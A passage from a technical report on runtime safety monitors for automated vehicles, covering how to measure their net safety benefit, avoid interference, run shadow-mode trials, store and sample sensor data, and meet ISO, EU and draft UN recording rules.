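| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions over the whole run | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

Measured frame by frame, the monitor seemed to remove about three-quarters of the hazard while reducing the car's availability by only 6.5%. Measured over whole runs, it prevented half of the accidents and reduced availability by 80%. Much of the difference in availability arises because a single false alarm ended the run. False alarms occurred in 6.5% of frames, so if errors were independent, the first would come on average about 15 frames into a 220-frame run.

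Even the second method cannot show whether this monitor would improve safety on a real road. The safety score counted only collisions with the pedestrian, so a needless stop could not reduce it. In traffic, some needless stops would cause rear-end collisions, which Availability Cost doesn't count either because it measures lost progress. The simulated car also stopped instantly, unlike a real car.

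The net-safety claim is that Safety Gain is not negative when the safety score counts every kind of harm, including collisions caused by false alarms and interference. To test it, the scenes must also be weighted by how often they occur in service. Without the monitor, about 15% of the simulated runs ended in an accident, a far higher rate than any acceptable vehicle would have, so the monitor had many more chances to help than it would in service.

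Another example shows that false alarms can make Safety Gain negative. A drone has to make an emergency landing, and a monitor rejects landing zones that look unsafe. If the monitor rejects every zone, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when scored zone by zone, but only about a third when scored by where the drone landed. In some cases it made the landing more dangerous by rejecting a good zone. A car would have the same problem if its monitor rejected a usable hard shoulder and the car stopped in a traffic lane instead.

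Other researchers have since adopted the three measures. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses them to evaluate a perception monitor because ordinary accuracy scores give every error the same weight, regardless of how hazardous it is.

### Keeping the monitor from disturbing the vehicle

Confiance.ai, a French research programme with more than 40 partners, including Renault, Valeo and Airbus, has drawn up five design principles for online monitors, which Kaakai and Raffi list. A monitor should detect all anomalies with as few false alarms as possible, be only as sophisticated as the monitored function's importance for safety requires, and manage its own complexity and performance. It should share no dangerous failure mode with the function it monitors. It should also have no unacceptable effect on the safety or security of the whole system, a requirement the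 programme calls innocuity.

The paper does not explain how to demonstrate any of these. For the effects of software faults, engineers can use the ISO 26262 concept of freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one element cannot spread to another in a way that could violate a safety requirement. Software can interfere with other software through timing, memory and the exchange of information.

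Suppose the monitor shares a computer with a controller that must issue a command every 30 milliseconds. The operating system can give the monitor 5 milliseconds per cycle and interrupt it if it takes longer. Memory protection can stop the monitor from overwriting the controller's data, and the network can limit how many messages the monitor sends. Engineers can then deliberately make the monitor loop forever, write to the wrong addresses or flood the network, and check that the controller still meets every deadline.

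Developers need to decide what the vehicle should do when the monitor crashes. If the vehicle waits for the monitor's approval before every command, a monitor crash will stop the car. If it drives on without approval, passengers lose protection that the safety case may depend on. One solution is for the monitor to send a regular signal that it is working, and for the vehicle to finish the trip at lower speed if the signal stops.

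A monitor can be free from interference and still fail at the same time as perception, for example when mud covers a camera that both use. In ISO 26262, the stricter term "independence" means that failures neither spread between two elements nor share a cause. To test for shared causes, engineers should measure how often the monitor catches the obstacles that perception misses. It might detect 99% of all pallets but only 60% of those that perception misses, and the break-even calculation should use the 60%.

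Innocuity is broader than either term because it also covers harm from a monitor that works as designed. For example, a monitor can meet every timing and memory requirement and still make the vehicle brake too often. Ferreira and colleagues describe simplicity as a key characteristic of safety monitors because it helps make them reliable. Simplicity also makes innocuity easier to show, since engineers can examine every path through a short rule checker but not through a large neural network.

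### What the newer standards add

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It covers both AI that performs a function and AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so a learned monitor needs its own safety argument, just as a learned pedestrian detector does. ISO considers the technology too varied and fast-changing for detailed requirements, so it gives guidance on building an argument for each project. The company also has to plan how to collect field data and re-evaluate the argument periodically during operation.

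The ISO standard gives field monitoring by systems outside the vehicle as an example of an indirect effect on safety, but it does not cover the development of AI that is not part of the vehicle. Developers of a data-centre monitor can still use the standard as a reference if they have no more specific guidance.

ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't provide the numbers for a break-even calculation. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the standard assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, and argues that this has not been done for level 3 systems. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, similarly find that the standard requires a traceable link between the safety of the vehicle and that of its AI but gives no specific method for making one. The break-even condition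 is a simple form of that link for a monitor, because it converts harm on the road into a maximum false-alarm rate.

ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), gives guidance at the level of the whole vehicle and covers level 3 and 4 systems from design to the period after release. Its example solutions include a quantitative risk balance and validation by computing collision rates. A company could compare simulated collision rates with and without the monitor, although the result would depend on how well the simulation represents other drivers. ISO marked the document for revision in December 2025, eight months after publishing it.

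*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that detects failures of an AI component and moves the vehicle to a safe state, with records linking each safety goal to a formal rule, the monitor's verdicts and an audit log. It presents this as a clear path to certification. Such records would let an auditor find out why the car stopped. To judge whether the monitor reduces overall safety, the auditor would also need to know how often it stops the car needlessly and what harm those stops cause.

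### Running the monitor silently

Before letting a monitor intervene, a company can run it on real vehicles with its output disconnected from the brakes. Engineers often call this shadow mode. The monitor processes live data in real time, but the vehicle only records the results. Engineers later review each alarm and decide whether an intervention would have been justified.

Silent running combines online monitoring with offline analysis. Kaakai and Raffi describe such a combination, in which an offline monitor supervises the online one by using stored data to adjust its settings and detect changes in its operating conditions.

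A silent trial gives good evidence about false alarms because it uses real roads, weather and sensors. If 100 cars each drive eight hours a day, a monitor at the break-even limit will raise about 58 false alarms daily, few enough for people to review them all. The trial also reveals some interference, since the monitor already uses the vehicle's processors, memory and network. It cannot reveal conflicts that occur only when the monitor sends a braking command, such as a clash with the factory-fitted emergency brake.

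Some alarms are hard to classify as true or false. Suppose the monitor would have braked for a pedestrian at the kerb, but the pedestrian looked up and stepped back. A reviewer might call the alarm false, although braking would have been sensible if the pedestrian had not looked up. Reviewers need a written rule for such cases before the trial starts, or they may count the doubtful ones in the monitor's favour.

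Missed failures are harder to find because they leave no alarm to review. Engineers can look for them in collisions, takeovers by test drivers and off-board analysis of the recordings. But at one dangerous failure every 10,000 hours, the 100 cars would need about a year to encounter 29 such failures. A working monitor could have prevented harm in about 21 of them. A company that waits for near-certainty may therefore cause more harm by delaying than it avoids, so it has a reason to rely partly on simulated failures.

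### Why a replayed log cannot show what braking would have caused

Engineers can also test a new monitor by replaying old recordings, which is much faster than a silent trial. Both methods show when the monitor would have raised an alarm, but not what would have happened next, because the car did not respond to the alarm.

Suppose a recorded car was travelling at a steady 15 metres per second when the monitor would have braked at 6 metres per second squared. After one second, the braking car would be 3 metres behind its recorded position. After two seconds, it would be 12 metres behind and travelling at 3 metres per second. The recorded camera images would then show the road from the wrong place. The driver behind was following a car that never slowed down, so the recording cannot show whether that driver would have stopped in time.

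Earlier research on neural networks for driving shows that recorded data can be misleading. In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021), Haq, Shin and colleagues tested three networks that steer a car from camera images. The networks predicted steering angles for stored images in the offline tests and steered a simulated car in the online tests. A mistake affected the next image only in the online tests.

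Both tests used the same 90 simulated scenarios. A network passed the offline test if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees, and the online test if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. The offline limit was 2.5 degrees because a car heading that far off course at 30 km/h drifts about a metre in 2.7 seconds.

| Network | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Tests disagreed |
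|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 40 | 1 | 45.5% |
| Chauffeur | 57 | 0 | 63.3% |
| Komanda | 53 | 1 | 60.0% |

In nearly all the disagreements, the offline test was too optimistic. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below one degree in every image, but the small errors accumulated and the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. The two exceptions were close to the thresholds, and the car passed online only because the road was short. A smaller study by the same group, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), had found disagreement in 44% and 34% of 50 scenarios for the first two networks.

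Haq and colleagues also looked for conditions, such as the type of road or weather, under which the offline test, which takes fewer resources, would be reliable. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they found no conditions that predicted agreement between the offline and online tests with a probability above 71%.

The percentages probably don't apply to today's vehicles, because the networks came from a 2016 competition, controlled only the steering and failed the online test in at least 80% of the scenarios. The study also tested driving networks rather than monitors. But the disagreement arose because stored data does not respond to the system's actions, and this is also true when testing any monitor that can brake. The pedestrian experiment by Guerin and colleagues shows a similar gap for a monitor.

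A simulator can calculate how the car and surrounding traffic would respond to braking, but the result depends on its model of human drivers. If simulated drivers always react within one second, hard braking will look safer than it is. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) therefore recommends moving gradually from simulation to the real world, improving both the simulator and the vehicle at each step. For a monitor that can trigger braking, engineers could have the car brake on a test track with a second car behind it and compare the result with the simulator's prediction.

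### Letting the monitor act

After a silent trial, a company could let the monitor first reduce speed slightly, then brake gently, and finally brake hard. Before each step, it would set a maximum false-alarm rate, and it would return the monitor to silent mode if the rate exceeded that limit. This limits the harm if alarms that seemed harmless in the silent trial turn out to be dangerous when the monitor acts on them in traffic.

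The most direct test would be to activate the monitor on a randomly chosen half of the fleet and leave it silent on the other half. In the original example, 200,000 hours of driving in each group would produce about 20 harmful failures in the silent group and between five and six in the active one. If the monitor also raised one false alarm every 100 hours, the active group would have about ten additional rear-end collisions, which together would do as much harm as two dangerous failures, so the monitor would still have prevented more than half the harm.

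This comparison includes the effects of interference and of other drivers' real reactions, which the earlier tests can only estimate. But it needs a lot of driving. If the vehicle had one dangerous failure every million hours, each group would have to drive 20 million hours to produce the same number of failures, and the driving software would probably have changed several times by then.

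## Storing and transferring the data for later analysis

Silent trials, replays and crash investigations depend on recordings, but an autonomous vehicle produces far more data than a mobile network can carry. The vehicle has to discard most of it, often within seconds and before anyone knows which parts will matter.

### How much data the sensors produce

Suppose a car has eight cameras, each taking 30 frames per second at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 12 bits per pixel. One frame takes up about 3.1 megabytes, so the eight cameras together produce about 0.75 gigabytes per second, or 2.7 terabytes per hour. Suppose also that compression reduces each camera's video to 10 megabits per second, and that the car can upload at a steady 20 megabits per second. This hypothetical example leaves out lidar and radar.

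| Data | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| One hour, uncompressed | 2.7 TB | 12 days |
| One hour, compressed | 36 GB | 4 hours |
| 14-second clip, uncompressed | 10.5 GB | 70 minutes |
| 14-second clip, compressed | 140 MB | 56 seconds |

The car could therefore send short clips while driving, such as the 14-second video that the Cruise robotaxi sent after its crash, but not everything. The best mobile network that Fezeu and colleagues tested was, on average, almost fast enough for the 80 megabits per second of compressed video, but the car would need that speed throughout the drive.

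Published figures for the amount of data a car produces vary widely. Cisco (2019) traces the often-quoted 4 terabytes per car per day to a slide that Intel presented in 2016. *AVS*, a paper on storage in autonomous vehicles (Wang, He and Shi, 2025), cites 14 terabytes per day for continuous recording. EdgeConneX, a data-centre company, gives roughly 1 terabyte per hour on its sales page *Data Ingest for Autonomous Fleets*. The car in the example would produce 4 terabytes in an hour and a half and 14 terabytes in just over five hours.

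Many sources on how much data autonomous vehicles record don't specify the number of cameras or whether the data is compressed. Data Center Frontier's *Rolling Zettabytes* gives a range of 300 gigabytes per hour for 720p video to 5.4 terabytes per hour for 4K, both at 30 frames per second. The lower figure matches uncompressed video from one camera at 24 bits per pixel. A 4K image has nine times as many pixels, which would give only 2.7 terabytes per hour, so the higher figure must include something else, such as a second camera.

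*Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (Alhabib and Yadav, 2024) gives a data rate for lidar of 10 to 70 megabytes per second, or 36 to 252 gigabytes per hour. In the example, this would add less than 10% to the total with uncompressed video, but would at least double the total with compressed video unless the car also compressed the lidar data.

Wang, He and Shi recorded three city drives of 11 to 12 minutes in an autonomous test car. They used one lidar, one camera at 10 frames per second and a satellite positioning receiver, which is far fewer sensors than a robotaxi carries. An average drive produced 33.8 gigabytes of raw data, or about 179 gigabytes per hour. Their software reduced this to 4.0 gigabytes, or about 21 gigabytes per hour.

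### From the sensor to the archive

New sensor data first goes into a buffer in the computer's memory. In a ring buffer, the newest data overwrites the oldest, so the buffer always holds, say, the last 30 seconds. Thirty seconds of video from the eight cameras would take up 22 gigabytes uncompressed or 300 megabytes compressed.

The buffer lets the car save what happened before a trigger. If the car brakes hard, the cause usually occurred in the preceding seconds, so the software copies the buffer to disk and continues recording. The software also has to record for long enough after the trigger. The first Cruise video ended before the car dragged the pedestrian, but it would have included the dragging if the recorder had continued until the car had stood still for 30 seconds.

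In *A Serverless Edge-Native Data Processing Architecture for Autonomous Driving Training*, Bally, Schötz and Limbrunner (2026) give three examples of triggers. One analyses vibrations to find rough roads. Another combines motion data with the average brightness of the camera image to find braking in the dark. The third uses an object-detection network to select frames that contain, for example, a person or a bicycle. They tested the triggers on a small embedded computer with replayed camera and motion data, but left out lidar because of its higher data rates.

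Triggers have to run during the drive without overloading the vehicle's computer. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) notes that rule-based triggers are efficient because they are simple. It proposes using a language model to turn an engineer's written request into a trigger that the vehicle can run. This could make new triggers quicker to write, but an engineer still has to think of what to request.

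The selected data goes to the on-board disk. Wang and colleagues built a storage system, AVS, that runs on a separate computer so it doesn't interfere with the driving software. It compresses each image and laser scan and writes it to a fast solid-state drive. It also records the time and location of each in an index, so an engineer can retrieve just the five seconds around an incident. When the car is idle, for example overnight, the system packs each day's files into an archive, moves it to a larger but slower hard disk and deletes the originals from the solid-state drive.

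Reducing the data takes computing power. AVS used about 90% of one processor core on a Raspberry Pi 5, compared with 16% for the least demanding method of recording the raw data. But with AVS, the 100 gigabytes reserved on the solid-state drive would last almost five hours instead of 34 minutes.

Solid-state drives also wear out as they write data. In the eight-camera example, a ten-hour shift produces 27 terabytes of uncompressed video, or 360 gigabytes if compressed. At one shift a day, a drive rated for 1,200 terabytes of writing would last about 45 days with uncompressed video and about nine years with compressed video.

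Data Center Frontier cites an estimate by the industry group AECC that vehicles will upload about 30% of their video to improve driving models and about 2% as a record of accidents and other incidents. At 20 megabits per second, uploading 30% of the compressed video in the example would take 72 minutes per hour of driving, so the vehicle could not upload even this share during the drive. Uploading 2% would take about five minutes per hour of driving.

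The car can transfer the rest of the data when it reaches a depot. A wired connection of 1 gigabit per second would transfer a shift's compressed video in 48 minutes, but the uncompressed video would take 60 hours. The depot's connection to the data centre can also become a bottleneck. If 100 cars share a line of 10 gigabits per second, transferring their compressed video takes eight hours, which just about fits into a night, while the uncompressed video would take 25 days.

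Another solution is to move the disks. EdgeConneX describes technicians removing disks from the cars and loading them at a data centre near the depot. AWS's *How Rivian transformed its Autonomy data ingestion* describes a test fleet that produces terabytes of data every day and uses a dedicated transfer site for bulk uploads. Moving the disks avoids the slow network, but someone still has to copy the data, and reading 27 terabytes from a disk at 500 megabytes per second takes about 15 hours.

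The cost of storage in the data centre depends on how long the company keeps the recordings. The 100 cars would produce 36 terabytes of compressed video per day, or about 13,000 terabytes per year. If storage costs $10 per terabyte per month, keeping one year's recordings would cost about $131,000 per month. If each car instead saved only twenty 14-second clips per day, a year's recordings would take up 102 terabytes and cost about $1,000 per month to keep.

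The company eventually deletes the data, which limits what it can investigate later. Suppose it deletes video after 90 days but keeps the lists of detected objects for five years. If engineers develop a better pedestrian detector, they can run it only on the last 90 days of video to find pedestrians that the cars missed.

### What later analysis loses when a vehicle keeps less

A vehicle that saves only triggered clips loses most of its record of ordinary driving, which engineers need for comparison. Suppose the archive contains 50 clips of hard braking in rain and 20 in dry weather. If the cars drove 100 hours in rain and 1,000 hours in dry weather, they braked hard 25 times as often per hour in rain. If they drove equally long in both, they braked hard only 2.5 times as often in rain. Engineers cannot tell which is true from the clips alone, so the car should at least record how many hours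 it drives in each condition, which takes almost no storage.

Fixed triggers can also save the same kind of event repeatedly. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the vehicle keep a compact summary of what the dataset already contains and save a new scene only if it brings the dataset closer to a target. For example, once the dataset contained the 1,000 scenes with cyclists at night that engineers wanted, the car would stop saving such scenes and look for something rarer. The paper describes the design but leaves testing it in real driving to future work.

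Sampling keeps data only from certain moments, such as one frame per second, so later analysis can miss what happened in between. Suppose a car must stay more than 10 metres behind the car ahead, and the log shows a gap of 11 metres in two readings taken two seconds apart. Drawing a straight line between the readings suggests that the car obeyed the rule, although the gap may have dropped below 10 metres between them.

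If the relative acceleration of the two cars can reach a, the gap between them could have fallen by as much as aT²/8 between readings taken T seconds apart. With an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared and readings two seconds apart, that is 2 metres, so the gap may have shrunk from 11 metres to 9. With readings one second apart, it could have fallen by at most half a metre, and the log would be enough to prove that the car obeyed the rule.

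*Offline and Online Energy-Efficient Monitoring of Scattered Uncertain Logs* (Ghosh and André, 2024) uses this kind of reasoning to analyse incomplete logs. The method starts from a rough model that includes every movement the system could make, then calculates every state the system could have reached between two readings. If none of these states is unsafe, the system was safe at every time step, even those missing from the log. Otherwise the verdict is "possibly unsafe", which may be a false alarm.

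The same calculation can determine when to take the next reading, an idea that Ghosh and André first published in 2022. Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed with a gap of 42 metres, and the gap must stay above 10 metres. If the relative acceleration is at most 4 metres per second squared, the gap will take at least four seconds to shrink to 10 metres, so the monitor needs no reading until then. If the gap were 12 metres, the monitor would need a reading after one second.

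In a simulation of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, this method took readings at 53 of 2,000 time steps and still proved that the car had obeyed the rule at every step. In *MoULDyS* (2023), a paper on the software, Ghosh and André point out that taking fewer readings saves energy, network capacity, processing and memory.

The method works only if the model covers everything that can happen. If a third car cuts in, the gap can drop instantly from 42 metres to 8, and a model with only two cars would not cover this. The method is also designed for a monitor that only observes. If the monitor had to trigger braking, waiting until a violation was possible could leave too little time to prevent it. The resulting log also contains few readings for checking any other rule.

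Summaries computed on board take up much less space than the compressed video. A list of 50 objects at 40 bytes each, updated ten times a second, comes to 72 megabytes per hour, about 500 times less. Ponso, Bonfitto and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Data Volumes Generated by Automated Vehicles*, estimated the data volumes for automated vehicles across Europe. They concluded that current infrastructure could not support uploading the raw sensor data, but that vehicles could upload processed data in real time. The amount of storage needed remains uncertain because no standard defines what the processed data should contain.

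A summary preserves the mistakes of the software that produced it. If perception misses a pallet, the object list omits it, and no later analysis of the list can find it. A summary also limits the questions engineers can answer later. If the car saves only the lowest time to collision of each trip, engineers cannot check whether it kept a safe distance, and a distance check can give the opposite verdict.

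Separate datasets can be hard to combine. *Extracting Insights from Large-Scale Telematics Data for ITS Applications* (2025) used data from passenger cars in Virginia, with one dataset of movements and another of events such as hard braking. The second dataset contained 1.25 billion events, but only 7.42 million journeys appeared in both datasets. For the other journeys, researchers could not match the events to the car's movements.

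Lossy compression keeps a record of the whole drive but removes detail. Wang and colleagues tested several methods on public driving recordings. For lidar, they divided space into cubes with 0.2-metre sides and kept one point per cube. This reduced the data to about a quarter of its original size, and a program that estimates the car's position remained as accurate. With 1-metre cubes, the program's average error rose from 1.8 to 30 metres.

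But a method that keeps the data one task needs can remove data that another needs. After this reduction, a brick on the road may be only a few points. The lost detail hardly affects the estimate of the car's position but could matter a great deal in a crash investigation. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues deleted nearly identical video frames, they removed 28% of the images without harming the tracking of cars, but the tracking of pedestrians became slightly worse. Pedestrians are smaller and move less predictably, so the tracking program depends more on the deleted frames to follow them.

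Compressing individual images had less effect. At a high-quality setting, JPEG compression reduced the images to about a quarter of their size with almost no effect on tracking. At a lower-quality setting, it reduced them to about an eighth, but the program confused pedestrians with each other slightly more often. The eight-camera example assumes a reduction to about one seventy-fifth. Video compression can achieve this by using similarities between frames, but the AVS tests do not show how well pedestrian detection would work on such video.

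Compression also makes it harder to reproduce a failure. A network that missed a pedestrian in the original image may detect them in the compressed version, or miss one it originally detected. The car should therefore save the network's original output with the video, and preferably keep full-quality images around triggered events. Wang and colleagues ask how to protect rare events from this kind of reduction but do not test a solution.

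### Failures that leave no record

The main weakness of triggers is that they save only events they can detect. Suppose a car fails to detect a child who steps into the road and jumps back just in time. The car does not brake or swerve, and its perception system reports no uncertainty, so none of the usual triggers fires. The ring buffer overwrites the images half a minute later.

Saving data only when a car detects a near miss can make a fleet look much safer than it is. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 near misses in a year, and the cars detect 900 of them and save a clip of each. Engineers who review the archive will find that the cars detected every near miss in it. They will not see the other 100, in which the cars were probably most dangerous. If they train the next version of the software on the archive, the training data will also contain no examples of these failures.

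More triggers can help, especially if they use different sensors. A trigger that compares raw laser measurements with the perception system's object list could save a scene in which that system missed a child. But someone has to anticipate each kind of failure before writing a trigger for it. Reis and colleagues point out that a system trained to detect unusual scenes has a similar limit, because it compares new scenes with a fixed set of old data.

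Another approach is to look for situations where models are uncertain. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, tested this with more than 100,000 recorded traffic scenarios from Waymo's public dataset. He trained five simple driving models, each on a different 80% of the data. For every moment in the recordings, he measured how much the models disagreed about acceleration and steering. He then trained a final model, sampling the moments with the most disagreement more often.

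He tested the final model in 1,000 other scenarios in a simulator and compared it with models trained in other ways.

| How the training selected moments | Collisions | Left the road | Ran a red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally often | 16.0% | 29.5% | 15.0% |
| All equally often, with added imitation of human drivers | 14.0% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| More often if hand-written rules rated them dangerous | 8.0% | 20.5% | 3.5% |
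| More often if the driver did something rare | 6.5% | 16.5% | 4.0% |
| More often if the five models disagreed | 5.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% |

Selecting by uncertainty reduced collisions from 16.0% to 5.5%. The fairer comparison is probably with the 14.0% in the second row, because the models trained on selected data also imitated human drivers at first, but the improvement is still large. The difference between 5.5% and 6.5% could be due to chance, so the study does not show that uncertainty is a better guide than rare driver behaviour.

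The study also used existing recordings and changed only how often the model trained on each moment. It did not test whether a car could use disagreement among models to decide what to record, which would require running several models on board. The models received lists of nearby road users instead of camera images, so if a child was missing from the list, all five could agree that the road was clear.

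Random sampling can find such failures because it does not depend on what the car detects. For example, a car could save the data from a randomly chosen 1% of its driving time. This would add only 3.6 gigabytes of compressed video per ten-hour shift. Each failure found in the sample would represent about 100 in the whole fleet, so engineers could estimate how many failures the triggers miss.

Random sampling finds few rare failures. If an unnoticed near miss happens once every 1,000 hours, a fleet of 100 cars driving ten hours a day would have about one a day. A 1% sample of that driving would include one about every 100 days. To find it, people or better detection software would have to review ten hours of driving from eight cameras every day.

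Failures can also be frequent even when a sample contains none. If reviewers find no failures in 1,000 random 14-second clips, they can be 95% confident that failures occur in fewer than 0.3% of clips, which could still mean a failure as often as every 78 minutes of driving.

Engineers can use the same storage more effectively by sampling some situations more often than others. If a car saves a random 10% of its data from intersections and 1% from elsewhere, each saved failure counts as ten if it happened at an intersection and as 100 if it happened elsewhere. The estimated total number of failures stays correct as long as the engineers know these sampling probabilities and weight the failures accordingly.

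Engineers can learn of failures without sampling when people outside the company report them. A passenger, a cyclist or the police may report that a car nearly hit someone at a certain time and place, and engineers can then find the recording if the car has not overwritten it. A 1-terabyte disk holds about 28 hours of the compressed video in the example, which is less than three shifts. To store two weeks of shifts, the car would need about 5 terabytes. It could keep the recordings on board and upload only the parts that someone requests.

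Videos from other people's cars can also cover places where the fleet has never driven. *Dash2Sim* (2026) turns ordinary dashcam videos into driving simulations and focuses on roadworks. It points out that searching a fleet's logs for rare events can find only those the fleet has already encountered. It also uses news reports and social media videos to identify cases from 2022 to 2026 in which automated and driver-assisted vehicles failed at roadworks.

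A dashcam usually provides video from one camera and no lidar data, so a reconstruction made from it is less accurate than one made from a fleet recording. People also tend to upload unusual events, which makes the videos useful for finding new kinds of failure but not for estimating how often failures happen. Random samples are better for estimating frequency, so a company needs both uploaded videos and random samples.

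### How privacy and tampering affect the record

Privacy rules and policies can remove information that a safety investigation would need. OECD's *Data in an evolving technological landscape* notes that much of the data that automated vehicles collect is likely to be personal. Cameras record people's faces and number plates, and records of a person's trips can reveal where they live. If a company blurs every face before storing the video, engineers may no longer be able to tell whether a pedestrian looked towards the car.

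Removing a vehicle's identity also limits later analysis. The Virginia data did not identify individual vehicles, so researchers could not connect one trip with another by the same car. This protects the driver's privacy, but it would also hide brakes that decline gradually over many trips. A company could instead replace the vehicle's identity with a random code and store the key separately. Engineers could then follow the car's condition over time, although its routes might still reveal who uses it.

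The rules may also differ between kinds of data from the same trip. According to its privacy policy, Waymo records video inside the car during trips but audio only during active voice calls. If a passenger shouted a warning before a collision, the recording would normally capture the passenger's movements but not the words.

Tampering is a concern because the company that stores a recording may be liable for the crash it shows. Alhabib and Yadav emphasise that the data must be secure against tampering, partly because investigators need it to reconstruct accidents. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, helps detect tampering because the file no longer matches its hash if someone changes even one pixel. The archive index in AVS has a field for such a hash.

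Someone who can change both a recorded file and the index containing its hash can calculate a new hash to match the altered file. The car can prevent this by promptly sending each hash to an independent organisation. A common type of hash takes up 32 bytes, so one per minute of recording would add less than 2 kilobytes per hour. If each hash also covers the previous one, investigators can detect a missing file as well as a changed one.

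If the car compresses a video or blurs faces after calculating the file's hash, the new file will not match that hash. The car therefore has to calculate a hash for the new version too and record what it changed. It should also record which frames it deleted as duplicates, or an investigator could mistake an ordinary gap for tampering. None of this helps if the car never saved the data from a near miss.

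## What the law requires to be recorded and reported

Companies decide most of what their vehicles save, but regulators increasingly set a minimum. They require companies to record data on the vehicle, analyse how vehicles perform in service, and report certain events to an authority.

Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a shadow and the car behind hits it. A recorder on the robotaxi saves the seconds around the collision. The manufacturer's engineers search the fleet's data and find 40 more cases of braking for shadows that month. The manufacturer then reports the collision to the regulator. It has now fulfilled its duties to record, analyze and report, but another of its robotaxis could brake for a shadow the same afternoon. None of the three duties makes a vehicle intervene in real time, because the recorder only stores data during the drive, and the analysis and report come later.

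### Rules that require the vehicle to react

The duty to react comes from the rules on how an ADS must drive. The European Commission's regulation requires an ADS to recognise when the conditions of its ODD no longer hold, to detect its own failures and to respond to both. New UN rules also require safe fallback strategies, according to a law firm's overview, Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). *ADS* (2026), from the vehicle regulation tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, lists an amendment proposed in June 2026 that would require a manufacturer to describe how the ADS responds to failures, for example by switching to a redundant system or by removing some automated functions.

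If the ADS relies on a person to take over, the UN rules also require it to check continuously that this person is awake and correctly seated. This makes online monitoring a legal duty, although it applies to the person rather than the software. In its comments on the January 2026 draft, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group for the US car industry, supports the principle but asks for clearer definitions, and points out that current monitoring systems can struggle with some lighting and eyewear.

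The other duty requires the vehicle to stay where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. This rule would have forbidden the Cruise robotaxi's attempt to pull over after hitting the pedestrian. The Alliance objects that the draft seems to assume an agent will be nearby and immediately available.

None of these duties requires a monitor separate from the driving software. A manufacturer could let the ADS's own perception system decide whether it is snowing too hard to drive, but would then have to justify that choice in its safety case, the structured argument, supported by evidence, that the ADS is safe enough.

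According to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal safety rule specifically for ADSs in force in May 2026. Manufacturers must still report safety defects to the regulator, and an inability to detect a dangerous failure might count as a defect.

### Which rules are in force

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) approved two texts that share a technical foundation. Their legal effects differ because they belong to different international agreements.

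Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States, China and Canada. It serves as a template for national rules and does not bind manufacturers directly. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each member should start a process to bring some or all of the text into its own law. A member that decides it cannot do so notifies WP.29 in writing and gives the reason.

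Draft UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include the EU, Japan and South Korea. It would bind the countries that apply it, and they would recognise each other's approvals. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles.

Regulation 185 was still a draft in early December 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that WP.29 voted to adopt it on 24 June. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) then gave the agreement's members six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object.

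Unless enough countries object, the regulation will be adopted and enter into force on the same day, around 30 January 2027. It will not apply in countries that have objected or have said they do not intend to apply it from that date. In its statement *Shaping the standard*, CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, expected implementation "around late 2026 or early 2027", but the notice period rules out 2026.

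The EU has had its own regulation since 2022, so it does not have to wait for the UN. The current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The EU regulation covers fully automated vehicles, while the UN texts also cover level 3 systems, which can require a driver to take over. Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add Regulation 185 to its approval system soon after the UN process ends.

| | Draft UN Regulation 185 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | US federal crash-reporting order |
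|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Open to objections | In force | Applies to the companies it names |
| Record data on the vehicle | Yes | Yes | No |
| Analyse vehicles in service | Yes | Yes | No |
| Report to an authority | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only crashes |
| React to failures while driving | Yes | Yes | No |

### What the recorder must save

The UN rules require a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes two kinds of data that the system must save. The first is a timestamped list of events, such as someone switching the ADS on or off, the vehicle leaving its ODD or a fallback beginning. The second is a detailed record of the seconds around a trigger such as a collision, including the vehicle's movements and sensor information.

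Suppose the list shows that the ADS started driving at 14:02:10, left its ODD at 14:31:05 because of heavy snow, began a fallback at 14:31:09 and hit a parked car at 14:31:16. An investigator can see that the ADS was in control and that it took four seconds to begin the fallback. If the ADS had not detected the snow, the list would contain no ODD exit, and the investigator would have to identify the snow from camera images or weather records.

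By April 2026, the UN working group on recorders had agreed to make camera images mandatory, from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs lists this amendment for both the technical regulation and Regulation 185. In the earlier storage example, 14 seconds of compressed video from eight cameras took up 140 megabytes.

This window would have been long enough for the Uber crash, since the car's radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Investigators could not have learned from the images why the software kept reclassifying her, so they would still have needed the software's records.

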